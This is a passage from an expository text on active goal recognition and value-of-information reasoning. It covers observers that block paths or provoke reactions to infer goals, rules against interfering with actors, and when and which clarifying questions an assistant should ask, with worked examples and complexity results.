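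To predict the actor's next move, the observer assumes that all optimal plans for a goal are equally likely. For example, if the airport gates are four cells ahead and two to either side, there are 15 shortest routes to each gate. Ten of them begin with a step straight ahead, so the passenger starts that way with probability 2/3 and otherwise steps sideways, which reveals the gate immediately. On average, the passenger takes 1.33 steps straight ahead before turning, compared with 4 in the worst case, so the goal becomes clear after 39% of the walk. With the barrier, it becomes clear after 17%.

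The best place for a block can depend on where the observer is standing. In another of their examples, an actor walks up a corridor toward one of two goals, and the observer can block a cell only from an adjacent cell. Blocking the nearer cell, I-1, would force the actor to turn after one step, so an observer that ignored time would choose it. Blocking I-2, just beyond it, would let the actor reach I-1 before turning.

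But suppose the observer needs two moves to get into position and a third to block either cell. By the time it is in position, the actor has taken two steps and is standing on I-1. I-2 is still free, so the observer blocks it and the actor must turn on its next step. The tree accounts for the delay because it contains no branch in which the observer blocks I-1 in time.

Gall and colleagues measured how long this search takes. They used grids with random obstacles or with rooms, two to four goals, and random starting positions, and discarded the many cases in which the observer could not make a difference. Computing time grew exponentially with the length of the best plan for the second-farthest goal, which limits how long the goal can remain unclear. That length was at most five steps in the cases they report, and they consider the exact method impractical for large problems. They did not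 measure how much sooner the observer learned the goal than a passive observer would have.

### Provoking a reaction

An observer can also provoke a reaction without blocking anything. Kabanza and colleagues (2010) proposed this for strategy games, where a player might threaten an opponent and learn its intentions from the response. Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues (2011), in *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions*, turned the idea into a selection rule. Their observer has a model of how an opponent with each intention would react to certain events. For each event it can cause, the observer simulates the possible reactions and calculates the average fall in entropy. It then causes the event with the largest average fall, if its uncertainty is high enough and the fall is large enough to justify acting.

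In 500 simulations, the opponent pursued two of five behaviors with very similar beginnings. The provoking observer gave the correct goals an average probability of 0.946, compared with 0.762 for a passive recognizer. It also recognized them earlier, by about 20% of the opponent's plan. Sometimes a provocation temporarily made a wrong hypothesis more likely. The rule covered only the opponent's immediate reaction, so it did not account for the risk that a provocation might leave the observer open to attack.

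Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, applied the same principle to self-driving cars. Their car was designed to infer whether another driver was attentive or distracted, which is a hidden state rather than a goal. It could edge into the driver's lane, brake in front of them or inch forward at an intersection. For each maneuver, it predicted how an attentive and a distracted driver would react, using a model in which the distracted driver cares less about avoiding collisions. It then chose the maneuver with the highest sum of the expected fall in entropy and a weighted score for ordinary driving, including safety.

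Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. In all three situations, the probing car judged their state more accurately than a car that only watched. It also adjusted its probing as it learned. For example, when it edged into a distracted driver's lane, it moved back to stay safe. The study shows that probing can work on people as well as on simulated opponents, but the group was small and a collision in the simulator would hurt nobody.

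### When interference replaces recognition

A change that makes the actor reveal its goal can resemble one that stops the actor from reaching it. Shvo and McIlraith tested what an observer would do if it could interfere. The observer could steal keys and change locks in the grid, shut down servers and delete files in the computer network, and break vehicles in package delivery.

Where possible, the planning program made goals unreachable instead of checking what the actor was doing, because of the task it had to solve. A check can turn out either way, so a plan that relies on one may not eliminate any goal, while stealing the only key to a room is certain to eliminate the goal of entering it. The task did not distinguish between an actor that did not want to enter and one that no longer could. An actor in front of the locked door may still want to go in, so the observer may have ruled out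 the true goal.

Shvo and McIlraith prevent this with a non-intervention rule, under which every plan that would achieve a candidate goal must still work after the observer acts. This is stricter than the condition in goal recognition design, which preserves only the lowest cost of achieving each goal.

| Observer's action | Every plan must still work | One cheapest plan per goal must remain | No rule |
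|---|---|---|---|
| Look without touching anything | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Block one of two equally short routes | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Force a detour | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Steal the only key | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The strict rule excludes the airport barrier, which removes ten of the 15 shortest routes to each gate, even though no passenger has to walk further. Shvo and McIlraith acknowledge that their way of enforcing the rule, a ban on actions that affect landmarks, restricts the observer as much as possible. The ban also rules out some helpful actions, such as unlocking a door that every route to a goal goes through. This matters much more when the observer is an assistant than when it is a detective.

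The weaker rule permits the barrier but protects only actors who can easily find another optimal route. A traveler who knows only one way to the gate may get lost when a barrier blocks that way, even if another route is equally short. Shvo and McIlraith suggest that an observer choosing an action could consider the actor's frustration as well as time and money.

The observer can also offer payments instead of placing obstacles. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the observer rewards certain actions in certain places. The offer is the same for everyone, but actors with different aims or abilities respond differently. The observer chooses the offer by weighing its cost against the entropy that would remain about the actor's type. In simulated grids, the observer identified the type more accurately and efficiently with payments than without them. The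 rewards are never negative, so they don't block or penalize any plan, but a large reward could still draw an actor away from its original plan.

### Actors who notice

Most of these methods assume an actor that responds to a change but does not wonder why it happened. A passenger who wants to hide which gate they are heading for can walk straight ahead for four steps without lengthening the route. The average of 1.33 steps then no longer applies, so the observer should plan for the worst case. In the search tree, it would replace the average over the actor's moves with a maximum, as in chess. The barrier is more useful against such a passenger, but one who is willing to take two extra steps can defeat it.

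Provocations are vulnerable to deception too, because an opponent who recognizes a test can react as if pursuing a different plan. Shvo and McIlraith suggest hiding the observer's actions from the actor when knowing about them could change the actor's behavior. Secrecy also raises ethical concerns when the actor is a person. Kasumba and colleagues warn that better models of human behavior could make goal recognition useful for unethical surveillance. Sadigh and colleagues say they did not test whether drivers would accept being probed.

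An actor may also change without meaning to deceive anyone. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state stays fixed, but noted that a defensive driver might become aggressive when the car edges in. The car could then measure the aggression correctly without detecting that its own move had caused it. A later simulation study, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), kept this assumption and left adaptation to future work. The problem is still open for newer cars that can talk to their drivers. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that such a car helps shape the behavior it observes, and makes it a research priority to establish the effects of the car's interventions.

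Some actors who notice the observer will want to help it. Five of the 15 shortest routes to each gate begin with a turn, so a passenger who sees a guide waiting to help can show which way their gate lies with their first step, without taking a longer route.

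## When is a question worth asking?

If the actor is willing to help, the observer can ask about the goal when the answer is worth the interruption. In the 1950s and 1960s, statisticians and engineers worked out how to judge whether information is worth gathering for experiments and business decisions.

Suppose an assistant is booking a trip for its principal, who wants to go to either Lisbon or Oslo and has a favorite among eight seat colors. The assistant considers all 16 combinations equally likely. Only the destination affects the trip's value to the principal, which is 10 for the right city and 0 for the wrong one.

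### Bits and benefits

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed to judge an experiment by how much uncertainty it removes on average. Applied to a question q, this is the expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y P(y) × H(b_y)

Here b is the current belief, b_y is the belief after answer y, and H is entropy. The assistant starts with log2 16, or 4 bits of entropy. An answer about the color leaves 1 bit, so the color question has an expected gain of 3 bits. The destination question has an expected gain of only 1 bit. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would ask about the color first and still know no more about where to send the principal.

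Lindley instead wanted to design experiments whose aim is "to gain knowledge about the world", not to reach a decision. Lindley's measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which Ronald Howard objected to using for decisions. In his 1966 article *Information Value Theory*, included in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), he points out that losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally probable.

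The alternative is to judge a question by the decision that follows it, as Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, did for experiments. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same idea to assistants based on language models. The value of acting now is the expected value of the best available action:

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

where θ is a hypothesis about what the principal wants and U(θ, a) is the value of action a if that hypothesis is true. The expected value after an answer is the average of V over the beliefs that the possible answers would produce:

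V_post(b, q) = Σ_y P(y) × V(b_y)

The value of information is the difference:

VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

| Question | Expected information gain | Value of acting now | Expected value after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which seat color? | 3 bits | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Which destination? | 1 bit | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The value of a question also depends on the assistant's other options. If the assistant could buy a flexible ticket worth 8 whichever city the principal wants, the value of acting now would rise from 5 to 8, and the destination question would be worth only 2.

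### The stopping rule

The assistant should ask the question with the highest value of information minus query cost, or act if no question has a positive result. At a query cost of 1, the destination question leaves a net gain of 4. The color question would not be worth asking even if color mattered a little. For example, if the right color added 0.8 to the value of the trip and a random choice added 0.1 on average, the question would be worth 0.7, which is less than the query cost.

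This comparison requires the benefit and the burden of asking to be in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director testing a new drug, who can count both in patients cured. For an annoyance with no obvious price, they suggest finding out what the decision maker would pay to avoid it and subtracting that amount. The amount is harder to establish for an interruption, since it depends on the principal and the moment.

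Now suppose that earlier trips have made the assistant 95% confident that the principal wants Lisbon. Booking Lisbon has an expected value of 9.5, so the destination question is worth only 0.5. Asking subtracts 1 from the payoff, so the assistant should book without asking. But if the right city were worth 100, booking now would be worth 95, the question would be worth 5, and the assistant should ask. The expected information gain about the destination is 0.29 bits in both cases, so the assistant cannot use it to tell them apart.

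With two possible destinations, a confidence of p in the likelier one and a stake of U, the rule is to ask if

(1 − p) × U > c

where c is the query cost. Dong and colleagues name the same three factors: how ambiguous the request is, how much is at risk, and how much effort the question demands. The rule can also be written as a confidence threshold, since it recommends asking whenever p is below 1 − c/U. At a cost of 1, the threshold is 90% for a stake of 10 and 99% for a stake of 100. An assistant with one fixed threshold therefore asks too often when little is at stake and too rarely when a lot is. Dong and colleagues criticize such thresholds because developers have to tune them for each task.

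Sometimes the assistant can learn as much by acting as by asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the principal's possible corrections in the value of acting. Suppose both cities are equally likely, the correct booking is worth 10, and asking a question subtracts 1 from that value, as does correcting a wrong booking. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Booking first is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, because the principal has to correct only half the bookings. If the airline also charges the equivalent of 4 to change the ticket, booking first is worth only 7.5 and the assistant should ask. Booking first also relies on the principal noticing the mistake.

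### The most an answer can be worth

Before considering particular questions, an assistant can calculate the most that any of them could be worth. The regret of an action is the difference between its value and the value of the best action for the principal's true goal:

regret(θ, a) = U(θ, a_θ) − U(θ, a)

where a_θ is the best action if θ is true. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this opportunity loss. Averaging it over the assistant's belief gives

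expected regret of a = Σ_θ b(θ) × U(θ, a_θ) − Σ_θ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

The first sum is the expected value if the assistant always learned the true goal before acting. It is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected regret. For that action, the second sum is V(b), the value of acting now. Its expected regret is therefore the first sum minus V(b), which is the expected value of perfect information.

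In the trip example, booking Lisbon has a regret of 0 if the principal wants Lisbon and 10 if they want Oslo. The expected regret is 5 when the cities are equally likely and 0.5 when the assistant is 95% confident that the principal wants Lisbon. No question or series of questions can be worth more than the expected regret. If the query cost is 1, the 95% confident assistant can book Lisbon without considering what to ask, because the query cost exceeds the most that asking could be worth.

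Raiffa and Schlaifer used this limit to rule out experiments that were too large, since a sample is never worth more than the expected regret of deciding at once. Once they had calculated the regret that would remain after a small sample, they could set a tighter limit on further spending. They also found that regret is often easier to estimate than total value. A shop deciding how much stock to order can ignore the cost of processing the invoice, because it is about the same for any quantity. Likewise, an assistant doesn't need to know how much a trip is worth overall, only how much worse the wrong trip would be.

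Howard imagined buying perfect information from a clairvoyant, and compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones. His main example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000.

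Learning the company's exact cost from the clairvoyant would add about $10,000 to its expected profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add about $281,000. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, so learning the bid to the nearest dollar takes one bit more than learning the cost. Knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to control whether it wins the contract.

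Partial information is often a better purchase than perfect information. In another article in the collection, Matheson compares several ways for the company to learn more about its cost. Building a prototype would reveal the exact cost but takes $20,000, about twice what that knowledge is worth. A complete analysis costs $3,000 and is worth about $3,500. The best choice is a rough estimate from three random samples of what the complete analysis might find, which costs $1,450 and is worth $2,270. A fourth sample would cost another $350 but add only $310 in value.

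### Why a free answer does not hurt on average

An assistant that updates its beliefs correctly can never expect to do worse by receiving a free answer. The best-known proof is by I. J. Good (1967). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who wanted to explain why people prefer a probability based on more evidence.

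The proof is short:

1. Let a0 be the best action under the current belief. Its expected value is V(b).
2. Suppose the assistant hears the answer but takes a0 regardless. Its expected value is still V(b), because the beliefs it might end up with, weighted by the probability of each answer, average out to its current belief.
3. In fact, the assistant can switch to a better action whenever the answer reveals one. So after every answer, the best action is worth at least as much as a0.
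4. The average over all answers is therefore at least V(b).

The two sides are equal if a0 is still one of the best actions after every possible answer. Otherwise, the answer has positive value.

A graph shows the same result. Let p be the probability that the principal wants Lisbon. Booking Lisbon is worth 10p and booking Oslo is worth 10(1 − p), so V is the higher of two straight lines. It falls from 10 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, then rises back to 10 at p = 1. Such a curve is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. A question with two possible answers moves the belief to one of two points, and the expected value after the answer lies on the line between them. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, a theorem that the average of a convex function is at least as high as the function of the average:

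Σ_y P(y) × V(b_y) ≥ V(Σ_y P(y) × b_y) = V(b)

The gain is positive only if the line crosses the bend at p = 0.5. If p is 0.5 and an answer will move it to either 0.8 or 0.2, the assistant can expect 8 instead of 5. But if p is 0.95 and the assistant asks whether the trip is for work, a yes (probability 0.8) would raise p to 0.99 and a no would lower it to 0.79. The assistant would book Lisbon either way, so the question is worth nothing, even though it is relevant to the destination. It still has an expected information gain of 0.07 bits, because entropy curves everywhere and any answer that changes the belief therefore yields some information, whereas V bends only where the best action changes.

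The proof assumes, among other things, that asking doesn't itself reduce the expected value and that the assistant uses the answer correctly. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident in Lisbon, but the answer it hears is right only 90% of the time, perhaps because it mishears the city. An assistant that knew this would still book Lisbon after hearing "Oslo", because its confidence in Lisbon would fall only to 68%. An assistant that trusted every answer would book the right city 90% of the time, so asking would lower its expected value from 9.5 to 9.

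Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases where even a perfect reasoner should refuse free information. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography would rather not know who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. Good's proof assumes that learning an answer does not affect the value of any outcome. An assistant planning a surprise trip would break this assumption if it asked the principal to choose between Lisbon and Oslo.

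In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a player would choose without any evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. The player then receives a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. A player who ignores the note can expect the whole dollar, while one who reads it will follow it and can expect 90 cents. The player's uninformed choice is linked to where the money is, and reading the note disrupts that link. Such cases are rare when an assistant asks about a trip, but the proof does assume that asking leaves the principal's goal unchanged, and a question can give someone an idea they did not have before.

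### When one question is not enough

So far, each question has been valued as if the assistant will act as soon as it has the answer. Choosing questions this way is called one-step selection. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both use it because longer plans are hard to compute. It fails when several answers are useful only in combination.

Suppose the principal has not yet chosen a city. There is a music festival in either Lisbon or Oslo, and the principal wants either to attend it or to avoid the crowds. The assistant doesn't know where the festival is or whether the principal wants to attend, and all four combinations are equally likely.

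| | Principal wants to attend | Principal wants to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Festival in Lisbon | Lisbon | Oslo |
| Festival in Oslo | Oslo | Lisbon |

If the assistant learns only where the festival is, or only whether the principal wants to attend, each city is still equally likely to be the right one. Each question alone is therefore worth 0, but the two together are worth 5. If asking a question subtracts 1, asking both brings a net gain of 3. An assistant that uses one-step selection would reject both questions and book a city at random.

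Switching to information gain about the destination doesn't help. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) illustrates this with a pair of facts that has the same structure. Knowing either fact alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, and knowing both leaves none.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls two facts complements when each is worth more to someone who already knows the other. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close together. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, since each is worth less to someone who already knows the other. In Howard's bidding example, the company's cost and the lowest rival bid are complements even though they are statistically independent. Learning both would add about $302,000 to the expected profit,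 while their separate values add up to $292,000. Knowing both lets the company avoid two mistakes. It may bid too high and miss a profitable contract if it knows only its own cost, and it may win a contract that loses money if it knows only the rival bid.

A piece of evidence can also look worthless on its own even though several of the same kind would be useful. Suppose the assistant is 80% confident in Lisbon and can search old messages for independent hints, each of which points to the right city 70% of the time. One hint for Oslo would lower its confidence in Lisbon to 63%, which is not enough to change the booking, but two would lower it to 42%, which is. A single hint is worth 0, while two are worth 0.26, three are worth 0.47 and four are worth 0.63. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that the value of repeated measurements can follow this kind of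 S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off.

One-step selection can make the assistant stop too early, but not too late. If one question is worth more than it costs, asking it is better than acting now, because the assistant can always act straight after the answer. The assistant may still pick the wrong question to start with. If no single question is worth its cost, the assistant can safely stop when expected regret is below the lowest question cost, because no plan can then be worth its cost. In the festival example, expected regret is 5 and a question costs 1, so the assistant should check combinations of questions before it stops asking.

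Planning several questions ahead is hard because there are many combinations. Ten possible questions make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and a good plan may choose the second question according to the first answer. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, point out that choosing the best next question at each step has no performance guarantee in general. They also prove that calculating the exact value of a set of clues can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, even when every clue depends only on one hidden fact, so a shortcut is unlikely. Choosing the best set is harder still in slightly richer models. However, they found efficient exact methods for chains, such as one sensor's temperature readings over time, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbors.

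### What information gain is good for

Information gain has the practical advantage of not needing a utility function. An assistant that interviews a new principal before the first request can't calculate how useful the answers will be, because it doesn't know what it will have to do. It can reasonably aim to learn as much as possible about the principal, an aim similar to that of Lindley's experimenter.

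Expected information gain can even be a special case of the value of information. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) note that Lindley's measure is a proper utility function. Suppose the assistant's only task is to state a probability for each hypothesis, and its reward is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. It does best by stating its actual belief, for an expected reward of −H(b). The value of a question then equals its expected information gain.

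Information gain can also be a better guide than one-step value when several questions are still to come. Suppose there are eight equally likely destinations and choosing the right one is worth 10. A guess has an expected value of 1.25. Asking "Is it Lisbon?" raises that to 2.5, and so does asking a question that splits the eight cities into two groups of four. The two questions have the same one-step value, but the first has an expected information gain of 0.54 bits and the second a gain of 1 bit. Three questions that each halve the list identify the destination and raise the expected value to 10, while three questions about single cities raise it only to 5.

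How well information gain works depends on which hypotheses the assistant distinguishes. The color question scored 3 bits only because the list treated trips with different seat colors as different goals. If the assistant merges all hypotheses that call for the same booking, two are left, and the color question scores 0 bits while the destination question scores 1. But merging can also hide the value of a useful first question. If the assistant keeps the four festival cases separate, each question has an expected gain of 1 bit, so it would ask both and find the right city. If it merged those cases by city, each question would score 0 bits.

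An assistant could therefore choose questions by their information gain about the facts that affect its decision, and use expected regret to decide when to stop. This would work in the festival example, where expected regret stays at 5 after the first answer and falls to 0 after the second. The assistant would still ask too many questions if expected regret stayed high but no remaining question could reduce it.

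## Which question should come next when the goals can be listed?

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it from yes-or-no answers. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of k answers, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k objects. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million objects, as *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) points out. By the same reasoning, an observer with N equally likely goals needs at least log2 N yes-or-no answers on average to identify the right one.

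To get close to this minimum, an observer must ask questions that each split the remaining probability, rather than the number of goals, roughly in half. Suppose four goals have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An observer that starts by splitting the list into two pairs always needs two questions. If it instead asks about the most likely goal first and then the next most likely, it needs 1.75 questions on average, which equals the entropy of its belief.

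If the observer can ask about any group of goals, a data compression method called Huffman coding finds the best sequence of questions. It joins the two least likely goals into a group, treats that group as a single goal, and repeats until everything is in one group. The observer then works backward from the final group, asking at each step which of the two joined parts contains the goal. This assumes that the observer can stop once it has worked out the goal. In the parlor game, the questioner must also name the object and hear a "yes". An assistant that confirms the goal before acting does the same, which raises the average in the example from 1.75 to 1.875 questions.

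### Uneven questions and wrong answers

Lists of hypotheses can be very long. In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017) studied students using a virtual chemistry lab. In one exercise, the student must find out which of four substances, A, B, C and D, react together. Some students mix them in pairs, while others mix all four in one flask. A student who has just mixed A and B could be doing either. Students also make mistakes and pursue several goals at once, so each new action may continue an earlier plan or begin another. On average, 19 hypotheses fit a student's actions after three actions, and 11,759 did after seven.

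If all 11,759 hypotheses are equally likely, the entropy is 13.5 bits, so about 14 perfectly balanced questions would identify the right one. Trying the hypotheses one by one would take about 5,880 questions on average. The table shows cases between these extremes, assuming every question splits the remaining hypotheses in the same proportion.

| Split between "yes" and "no" | Information per question | Average number of questions |
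|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1 bit | 13.5 |
| 70–30 | 0.88 bits | 15.3 |
| 90–10 | 0.47 bits | 28.8 |
| 99–1 | 0.08 bits | 167 |

A slightly uneven question is almost as good as a balanced one, so the observer doesn't need to find a perfect split.

The table also assumes that every answer is correct. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, use a formula for the expected information gain when an answer is wrong with probability ε:

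EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and H(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. The first term is the uncertainty about which answer the observer will hear, and the second is the part due only to errors. With an error rate of 10%, a balanced question yields 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so finding the right hypothesis among 11,759 takes at least 25 questions instead of 14. A question with a 90–10 split loses a larger share of its information, falling from 0.47 bits to 0.21.

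If answers can be wrong, the observer can't rule out a hypothesis because of one answer. Instead, it applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 0.9 for hypotheses that fit the answer and 0.1 for the others. Repeating the question helps only if the errors are independent, and someone who misunderstood it the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

### Asking about part of a plan

Mirsky and colleagues have the chemistry observer ask about a single plan, which may be part of many hypotheses. If it asked whether one complete hypothesis was correct, a "no" would remove only that hypothesis. Asking the student to describe everything they intend to do would take time and could lead to mistakes.

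A plan in their system is a tree with the goal at the top. The branches break the goal into smaller and smaller steps, ending in basic actions. Since the student is still working, some steps are open, meaning the plan doesn't yet specify how the student will carry them out. A hypothesis is a set of plans that together explain everything the student has done so far.

Two relations between plans determine what the observer can conclude from an answer:

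- Plan q is a refinement of plan p if filling in open steps of p produces q. Every plan also counts as a refinement of itself.
- Two plans match if some plan is a refinement of both.

The observer picks a plan and asks whether the student intends to carry out some refinement of it. Suppose one hypothesis contains the plan "test pairs, with A and C next" and another contains "test pairs, with C and D last". If the observer asks about the first plan and the student says yes, the second hypothesis could still be correct, because a student who will test A and C next and C and D last fits both descriptions. The observer therefore can't safely keep only the hypotheses that contain a refinement of the first plan. That rule would remove the second hypothesis, because its plan doesn't specify that A and C come next.

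Under the correct rule, the observer responds to a "yes" by keeping every hypothesis with at least one plan that matches p, and to a "no" by removing every hypothesis that contains a refinement of p. A "no" about a general plan therefore removes more hypotheses than a "no" about a specific one. In the example, if the student says no to "test pairs", the observer removes both hypotheses, but if the student says no to "test pairs, with A and C next", the observer removes only the first.

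Mirsky and colleagues prove that, if all answers are truthful and accurate, this process never removes a hypothesis that could still develop into the student's actual set of plans. But because the process removes hypotheses outright, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the correct hypothesis.

Someone other than the actor can answer the questions. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (2016), a short early version of this work, gives the example of a system administrator who notices suspicious behavior and asks a security expert about it. So questions can be useful even when the actor would not cooperate.

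### Choosing which plan to ask about

Mirsky and colleagues compared four ways to choose the plan. The observer could choose the plan with the highest expected information gain, the one with the highest total probability across all hypotheses, one from the single most probable hypothesis, or one at random. They tested each method on 35 recorded student sessions, in which experts had labeled the correct hypothesis, and on 100 simulated problems. The table shows the average number of questions asked after seven observed actions.

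| Policy | Chemistry lab | Simulated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Highest information gain | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| Most probable plan | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| Plan from the most probable hypothesis | 21.6 | 19.9 |
| Random plan | 27.8 | 28.7 |

In the chemistry lab, most of the saving came from asking about plans instead of complete hypotheses. Even asking random questions about plans took 28 answers, compared with the thousands needed to try hypotheses one by one. Choosing questions by information gain saved about ten more answers.

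Asking about the most probable plan reveals very little if the observer is already almost sure of it. In the chemistry lab, this policy still came within one question of information gain, and the difference was not statistically significant. But during the first five questions, information gain reduced the list significantly faster than every other policy. Those questions matter most, because few students would tolerate 18 interruptions.

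The simulated problems had only 25 hypotheses on average, so about five balanced questions would have been enough if the available questions could tell all the hypotheses apart. The questions could not do this, and about 30% of the hypotheses remained at the end. The process stops only when one hypothesis remains or there are no plans left to ask about. An observer could have avoided the useless questions by stopping once no question had any expected information gain.

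### Why the best sequence is hard to find

An observer that always asks the question with the highest information gain plans only one question ahead, so it may not find the shortest sequence overall. A complete strategy is a decision tree, in which each answer leads either to another question or to an identified goal. Huffman coding finds the best tree only if the observer can ask about any group of goals, but in the chemistry lab the observer can ask only about plans that occur in the hypotheses.

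*Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) shows that finding the best tree from a fixed list of questions is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no method can always find it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

Hyafil and Rivest's proof, which the teaching page *Decision Tree* explains, starts from a puzzle already known to be hard. Given a set of items and a list of triples, the task is to choose triples so that every item is in exactly one chosen triple. The proof turns each triple into the question "Is it one of these three?" and each item into the question "Is it this one?" The most efficient tree would ask about the chosen triples in turn, so that each "no" rules out three new items, and use single-item questions after a "yes". If the chosen triples overlap or miss an item, the tree needs more questions in total. A fast method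 for finding the best tree would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Even a nearly optimal tree can be hard to find. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) states that guaranteeing an average cost less than ln m times the minimum is also NP-hard, where m is the number of hypotheses. For 11,759 hypotheses, ln m is about 9.4. This limit applies to the general problem, where some hypotheses can be much more likely than others. The problem may be far easier for a particular list of questions.

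### How much worse greedy selection can be

The greedy rule chooses the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. When answers are yes or no and contain no errors, that question also has the highest information gain. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), showed that such rules are not optimal and noted that researchers often described them as if they were. The rule doesn't account for how a question affects the usefulness of later ones. For example, the hypotheses may form several clusters, each quick to search once the observer knows it is the right one. Finding that cluster may require questions that initially look less efficient than others.

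The greedy tree can need far more questions than the best tree if the probabilities are very unequal. Dasgupta describes lists of 2n + 1 hypotheses for which the best tree averages fewer than three questions, while the greedy tree averages at least n/2. With 41 hypotheses, the greedy tree averages at least ten questions.

However, Dasgupta also proved that the greedy rule never needs more than 4 ln(1/p_min) times the minimum average number of questions, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. The proof needs a measure of progress that gets no larger for a given question as the list shrinks. Information gain doesn't qualify, because an uneven question can become balanced after another answer. Dasgupta instead used the probability that a question eliminates. If a total probability of a lies with the hypotheses for which the answer would be yes, and b with the others,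 the question eliminates

2ab ÷ (a + b)

on average. As other answers remove hypotheses, a and b can only fall, and the result falls with them.

Golovin and Krause studied a class of problems with such diminishing returns in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010). In the festival example, the eliminated probability diminishes from 1/2 for the first question to 1/4 for the second, although value does not diminish because each question is useful only together with the other. Diminishing returns also save computing time, because the program doesn't have to recalculate a question's score if its old score is already below the best current one. This made selection about 4 to 40 times faster in two tests with sensors.

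Golovin and Krause originally claimed a bound of ln(1/p_min) + 1 for the greedy rule. In 2017, Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the general proof behind it, and the corrected paper gives the square of that bound. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) proved a logarithmic bound. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan then proved a bound of 4(1 + ln Q) in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022), where Q is the amount of progress needed to finish.

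Bounds that depend on p_min become very weak if one hypothesis is extremely unlikely, even when the list is short. Zhuo and Nagarajan avoid this problem with a slightly different rule, which chooses the question that eliminates the most hypotheses on average per unit of cost. Their bound depends only on the number of hypotheses. It also covers questions with different costs and more than two possible answers.

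| Source | Greedy cost, as a multiple of the minimum | With 11,759 equally likely hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta | 4 ln(1/p_min) | 37 |
| Golovin and Krause, corrected | (ln(1/p_min) + 1)² | 108 |
| Zhuo and Nagarajan | 8(1 + ln m) | 83 |

These are worst-case limits, and greedy selection usually does much better. In the chemistry lab, it needed 18.3 questions, about a third more than the 13.5 that perfectly balanced questions would need if the hypotheses were equally likely. The bounds do rule out results as bad as those from trying hypotheses one by one, which takes over 400 times the minimum number of questions for a list of this length. They also assume answers are always correct. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) extended the approach of Golovin and Krause to answers that can be wrong.

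### Questions as programs

Some sets of hypotheses are easy to define but too large to go through one by one. The game Battleship, in which players search for ships hidden on a grid, is a common test case. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand and colleagues used an 8-by-8 grid with four colored ships, each two to five tiles long. There are up to 15 billion ways to place the ships, including those in which ships overlap.

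To choose between questions, the observer has to know what the answer to each one would be on each possible board. In *Question Asking as Program Generation*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017) solved this by writing each question as a small program. For example, "How long is the blue ship?" becomes `(size Blue)`, and "Is the red ship longer than the blue ship?" becomes `(> (size Red) (size Blue))`. Running the program on a possible board produces the answer for that board. Running it on many boards shows how likely each answer is, and therefore how much information the question is expected to provide.

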